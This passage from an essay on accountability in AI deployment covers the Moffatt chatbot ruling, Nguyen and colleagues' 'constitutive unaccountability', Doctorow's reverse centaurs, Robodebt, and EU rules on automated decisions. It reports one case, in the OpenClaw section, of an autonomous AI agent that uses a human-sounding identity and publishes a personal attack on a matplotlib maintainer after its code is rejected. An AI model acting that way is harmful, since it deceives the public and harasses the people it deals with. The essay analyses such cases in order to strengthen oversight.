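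The ruling shows that a legal body can reject "the chatbot did it" in a few sentences. It suggests that Brown is too pessimistic, since an ordinary legal claim against a company worked just as well when the company had used an algorithm. But Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. Moffatt also waited almost 15 months from the first refund application for a sum that many people would not have pursued, and Rivers did not order any change to the chatbot. Australian tribunal members had rejected averaging just as firmly, but the department kept using it. A ruling repairs a feedback link only if the losing side changes its system as a result, and C$812.02 gives an airline little incentive to do so.

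### OpenClaw and constitutive unaccountability

Moffatt knew whom to sue, but Nguyen and colleagues describe arrangements where nobody is available to answer, no matter how much effort anyone makes. They call this constitutive unaccountability. They compare being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to create the director's position and give it to someone who can fill it, and expertise isn't enough to make someone a director. They argue that an AI system can't fill the position of the accountable party because it can't experience punishment or remorse.

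The researchers began with a database search that returned 472 results. After screening these and following up citations, they analysed 15 papers. They then reread interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical specialists, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. From the papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and grouped them into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as responsibility spread across a supply chain. One condition came up repeatedly in the interviews but in none of the 15 papers, which is that people building AI systems often don't know which standards apply to them.

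The conditions can also reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system opaque, which makes it harder to supervise in real time. Nguyen and colleagues found eight such connections between categories, counting only those supported by at least three passages.

They turned each condition into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the project rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of its maintainers, Scott Shambaugh. The agent used a human-sounding identity with its own blog and social media account, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he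 saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

The agent also posted an apology, then immediately went on submitting code to other projects. A gate attendant who apologises to a bumped passenger might at least mention the problem to a manager. An agent can apologise fluently without its operator ever reading the complaint, so the person who complained may think someone has listened.

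Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. They found no evidence of people deferring to the machine's judgement, of anyone arguing that the system was too complex to govern, or of pressure for profit. The total is less damning than it sounds because three of the questions ask whether the AI system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. On their own view of AI, every system fails all three, however well its owners run it. The evidence came from only three public sources about one product, which they describe as the most autonomous agent system publicly documented. They acknowledge that choosing this product may have raised the count, that their literature search used a single database and that they had conducted the interviews for a different project.

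They change Davies's idea by defining an accountability sink as a system designed to absorb blame so that nobody can identify who is answerable. This definition resembles his publisher's description of the book, but it leaves out the broken link between a decision and feedback from the people it affects. They pair the term with "rationalized unaccountability", Vesa and Tienari's term for how organisations exploit such systems by presenting AI as objective.

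The omission affects the remedy. An organisation can repair a broken feedback link by getting complaints to someone who can change the decision. If unaccountability is constitutive, no such person exists, so a new complaints channel would not help.

Nguyen and colleagues' own appendix suggests that this second situation is rare. It classes only three of the 20 conditions as wholly impossible to overcome, the same three that concern the AI system itself. A fourth is impossible to overcome only where no applicable law exists. Most of the rest would need new rules or incentives, but existing measures would be enough for three. One of those three is the lack of a clearly responsible person within an organisation, which managers can fix by appointing one. That hardly seems to make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". Nguyen and colleagues answer that effort fails only while the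 arrangement stays the same, but this makes their claim nearly true by definition.

The narrower claim, that an AI system cannot itself be the accountable party, is much stronger, but it doesn't imply that nobody can be. As one interviewee remarked, if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. The OpenClaw agent also had an operator. If the law had required operators to register their agents, Shambaugh could have complained to someone able to switch this one off.

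### Would a better model help?

In his mid-2024 conversation with McKenzie, Davies doubted that language models could cope with anything truly new. He said they seemed to average over past responses, whereas people and long-lived organisations can reorganise themselves to deal with a shock. He admitted this was a metaphor. As of late 2026, his doubt looks weak as a claim about problem-solving, since models have solved problems that no person had solved. His point about reorganisation is harder to judge, because it depends partly on what authority people give a model.

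The argument about feedback doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The person in the Robodebt example earned A$13,000 in half a year and then truthfully declared no income. A neighbour might earn the same A$13,000 at a steady A$500 a fortnight all year, claim benefits in the second half and falsely declare no income. If both employers reported only a yearly total, the two files would contain the same figures. Any system that decides from those figures alone has to treat both people alike, so it will either bill someone who owes nothing or miss a real debt. A very intelligent system could detect that it can't distinguish the two cases and request payslips, but somebody would have to allow the request and let the payslips change the result.

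Davies's hope for language models rests on their skill at condensing information, so more capable models could help a great deal. He recalled Stafford Beer's joke that companies using their first mainframe computers to speed up existing accounts were like someone who hired Einstein, Newton and Galileo and had them memorise the phone book. A more capable model would be better at either of two jobs a benefits department might give it. The department could waste the model by having it send a courteous reply to every complaint and file the complaint away, or it could have the model read all the complaints and report to senior officials that averaging was failing people with irregular work.

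The department could also let the model change the averaging rule itself. Complaints would then reach a system that could change the rule, and decisions might improve quickly. But people with wrong debts would still have nobody to question or penalise for the rule unless the law made a person answerable for it. Under Davies's law, the obvious candidates are the officials who could revoke the model's authority.

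## People who take the blame for AI systems

An organisation that uses AI may well name a person to answer for it, but that person may rank far below the officials who could switch it off. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, applies Davies's term to people in this position. For Doctorow, the accountability sink is a human reviewer who checks or approves a machine's output and whose main use to the employer is to take the blame for its mistakes.

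### Reverse centaurs

In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) gives himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote a remark but had forgotten which podcast it came from, so he ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription model on his laptop, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording.

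Doctorow thinks the distinction explains why some people love AI tools and others find the same tools worse than useless. In his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he bets that the first group chose their tools and the second "had AI imposed upon them" (quoted in Solove, 2026, *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*).

Many reverse centaurs have bad jobs, like the Amazon drivers who lose points when a camera records them looking the wrong way. Some also take the blame for the machine's mistakes, and Doctorow's main example is a radiologist. Doctorow, who had cancer at the time, said in a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, that he would be delighted if his hospital bought software that gave its radiologists a second opinion. He said they might read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, but they would find more tumours.

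He expects vendors to make a different offer. In the version he gave in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI* (2026), a hospital has ten radiologists who together cost $3 million a year and each read 100 X-rays a day. It fires nine of them, splits the $2.7 million it saves with the AI company, and has the tenth approve the AI's reports. If the AI misses a tumour and the patient dies, the hospital blames the radiologist.

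In an eight-hour day, each of the ten radiologists had 4.8 minutes per X-ray. The one who remains has 1,000 reports to approve, at about 29 seconds each. A report that misses a tumour looks like a clean report, so the radiologist can find the tumour only by reading the X-ray again. At the old pace, the radiologist has time to reread 100 of the 1,000. If the hospital picked those 100 at random, even a radiologist who never made a mistake would catch only about a tenth of the AI's misses. That share could be much higher if the software flagged doubtful cases.

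Doctorow is describing what vendors want to sell, and he admits that it may not happen to radiologists. They are in short supply, and some have told him that they dictate how hospitals use the tools. He also says that AI can't do the jobs companies buy it for, which is a much weaker claim in late 2026 than when he started making it. His argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because a better system makes fewer mistakes and so gives its reviewer less practice at spotting them. Doctorow compares these reviewers to airport screeners, who are very good at finding water bottles, which they see all day, and bad at finding the guns that government testers smuggle past them.

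### The summer reading list

In May 2025 Hearst published a summer reading guide full of books that a chatbot had invented. Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, contacted the freelancer whose name was on the list and found him embarrassed and contrite. Koebler then noticed that the same freelancer had written nearly all of a 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had worked on similar lists with two other interns, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

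Doctorow concedes that nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use AI, although he thinks no one could have done so much work without it. But the freelancer could have looked up each title in a library catalogue in about a minute and deleted any book that wasn't there. By Davies's law, he was accountable for at least those entries. The workload would be a better excuse for subtle errors scattered over 64 pages.

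The publisher had more power over the result, because it could have hired more writers or had someone else check the list before printing it. Readers saw only the freelancer's name. Doctorow is right that this arrangement protects the publisher, but the freelancer was not as helpless as the radiologist who had 29 seconds per report.

### Blame and feedback

Doctorow credits Davies with the phrase but changes its meaning. Davies uses it for arrangements in which nobody takes the blame, as when an airline bumps a passenger and the gate attendant can point to company policy. Doctorow uses it for a person who takes the blame for an AI system, such as a radiologist who has signed the report.

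This is closer to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. The term describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The definition "someone who cannot change the outcome shields someone who can" misses one of these cases and also covers too much. It fits the gate attendant, the radiologist, and even KLM, which took the public's anger over the squirrels in place of the Dutch authorities. It doesn't fit the unread student-aid inbox, because no person was doing the shielding. But it does fit a receptionist who endures patients' shouting and passes every complaint to the surgeon. The receptionist shields the surgeon from the shouting,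 but the surgeon still learns what went wrong.

It works better to ask separately who takes the blame and whether feedback gets through.

| Case | Who takes the blame | Does feedback reach someone who can change the process? |
|---|---|---|
| An airline bumps a passenger under its policy | Nobody | No |
| A hospital blames the radiologist for a missed tumour and changes nothing | The radiologist | No |
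| A hospital blames the radiologist, then cuts the workload | The radiologist | Yes |
| Google engineers write a blameless postmortem | Nobody | Yes |

A hospital that blames the radiologist and then cuts the workload has a moral crumple zone but no accountability sink. It has treated one employee unfairly, but its next patients are safer. The two problems probably tend to occur together, because blaming a person gives an organisation a reason to stop investigating. Once the hospital has attributed the missed tumour to human error, nobody has to ask about the software or the 29 seconds.

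### Defending decisions one did not make

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in their jobs. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), all of them had used one regularly for at least three months, and the interviews lasted about an hour and a half.

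The researchers found AI in three roles. As an assistant, it advised a professional who still made the decision. As a manager, it allocated work or set schedules, and anyone who departed from its plan had to justify doing so. As an arbiter, it made the decision itself, for example by refusing a loan, and a worker had to explain the result to the customer. One finance worker told them, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another said the system left staff uninformed.

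Lee calls this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry: workers remain answerable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. The people explaining loan refusals wanted reasons they could give customers, including what the customer could have done differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

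Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers chose contrasting cases and did not talk to the customers or to the managers who bought the systems. The loan officers resemble Davies's gate attendant more than Doctorow's radiologist. They have to defend the decision, but the interviews don't show anyone punishing them for it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people held a human team member more responsible for a morally bad outcome the team caused if the other member was an AI than if it was another human. The researchers found this notable because earlier work had shown that people were quick to blame AI when they could. If the result holds in real workplaces, a moral crumple zone can form without an employer planning it, because outsiders will look for a human to blame and settle on the nearest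 one.

Reviewers don't seem to hold an AI system or its developer more responsible when their own power to intervene is limited. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people to oversee an AI system using decision-support software that gave each of them six, four, two or only one option for intervening. Participants with one option had no choice to make, yet they held the AI and its developer no more responsible than participants with six options did.

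### Naming a responsible person

A common remedy is to make a named person accountable for each system. In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published an article by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe. They had asked 29 experts whether they agreed that responsible governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 72 per cent agreed, 17 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. One panellist, Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision.

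It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it. This is harder than naming a responsible person on a form, which a company can do in a minute. The vote shows that most of the panel don't want an AI system to carry the responsibility, but not that the person named on the form can carry it.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that the officials who answer for an AI system need both discretion, meaning room to decide otherwise, and an aversion to punishment. Schmitz and Bryson reason that accountability works by rewarding and penalising people, so it works only on someone whom a penalty reliably deters. Engineers can design an AI system to respond to penalties, but an operator can as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of the penalties.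 People in moral crumple zones meet only the second condition, since they fear punishment but have no discretion.

Davies's law supplies only the condition about discretion. The Robodebt affair shows why the other condition matters, since the former agency heads had held plenty of power but could no longer be sanctioned for misconduct because they had left the public service. Schmitz and Bryson also describe an old bargain in public service, in which officials give up much of their freedom to decide and in exchange carry little blame as long as they follow the rules. An employer breaks that bargain by making a reviewer follow the machine and then blaming the reviewer for the machine's errors, because the reviewer gives up the freedom to decide but isn't protected from blame.

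Under Davies's law, the person named as accountable for a bank's lending software would need the authority to reverse a refusal and to suspend the software when many refusals are wrong. A loan officer who can only explain the refusals has neither power, so the accountable person would have to be whoever runs the lending operation.

They would also need time. In a newsletter post, *the most important number* (2026), Davies asks how many words of ordinary business English a manager can check in a day "without their mind wandering and without going mad". He gives no figure, but suggests looking for one at newspaper editorial desks or in bank compliance departments. A manager who could check 200 words a minute for four hours would get through 48,000 words, and a handful of AI agents could write more than that in a morning. Davies expects every company to persuade itself that its own people can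 exceed the safe limit. It may not notice the mistake for a long time, because mental fatigue, unlike physical fatigue, doesn't stop people from working.

One of Davies's readers pointed out that machines are very good at monitoring things that rarely go wrong. A company could have a second AI system pick out doubtful passages, so that the manager has less to read and can read it more carefully. Errors that both systems miss would still get through, so the manager should also read a random sample. But cutting the load too far can leave the manager with too little to stay alert. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, warns that reviewers can face this problem and the opposite one, too much to verify, sometimes on the same day, and that the two need nearly opposite responses.

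The person named as responsible also needs enough information to judge the system's output. According to Knowable Magazine, the neural networks radiologists use typically don't show how they reached a result, so a radiologist who disagrees with one can't easily tell whether it has made a mistake or detected something a human would miss.

Schmitz and Bryson answer that people can judge a system by its results without knowing how it works. If software marks the disputed points in two documents, an official can read both and see whether it found the right ones. They think such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy, but they fail when the right answer depends on facts outside the file, as it did when Robodebt averaged people's pay, or on future events. A bank can't verify from a loan application that the applicant will default, and if it refuses the loan, it never finds out whether they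 would have.

### Appeals and the right to a human

Another remedy is to repair the feedback link, starting with the person the decision hurt. An appeal must be able to reverse the decision, and someone must keep a record of appeals and be able to use it to change the rule. Suppose a bank's software refuses 60 people whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency, and 15 of them appeal and win. If the bank only corrects those 15 decisions, it will make the same mistake next month. A record of the appeals lets someone notice what the 15 had in common, change the rule and reopen the other 45 cases.

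Naming a person is still useful because somebody has to read the record. Under Davies's law, that should be somebody who can change the software. The loan officer should be able to add cases to the record and, when the software does something intolerable, send a red-handle signal to have it stopped.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Because the article covers only decisions made without a human, a company could avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit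 score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or job applicants. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what Davies's law would require. The Act also lets people affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation of the AI's role. These provisions were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses like lending and hiring.

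Neither law requires an organisation to change a faulty rule after several people have won their appeals. A bank could give each of the 15 applicants a careful human review and leave its software unchanged.

### Reviewers with power

Human review can still be useful. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow wrote that a radiologist should spend as long on an X-ray as before, then check the AI's result and look again if it differs. This way, the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result and has time to act on any difference. If the radiologist and the AI each missed 10 tumours in every 100, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about one in 100. The gain shrinks if they tend to miss the same tumours, or if the radiologist dismisses correct warnings.

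As AI systems improve, they may miss so few tumours that human review adds little. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list other reasons to keep a person involved. A reviewer can adjust a decision to circumstances, help a system cope with failure, justify the outcome or protect the dignity of the person it affects. Most of these depend on what the reviewer has the power to do. The loan officers in Lee's study could hear about a customer's medical emergency but had no way to take it into account in the decision. Before Robodebt, the Australian officials who checked suspicious benefit files could contact an employer and find out what someone had actually earned.
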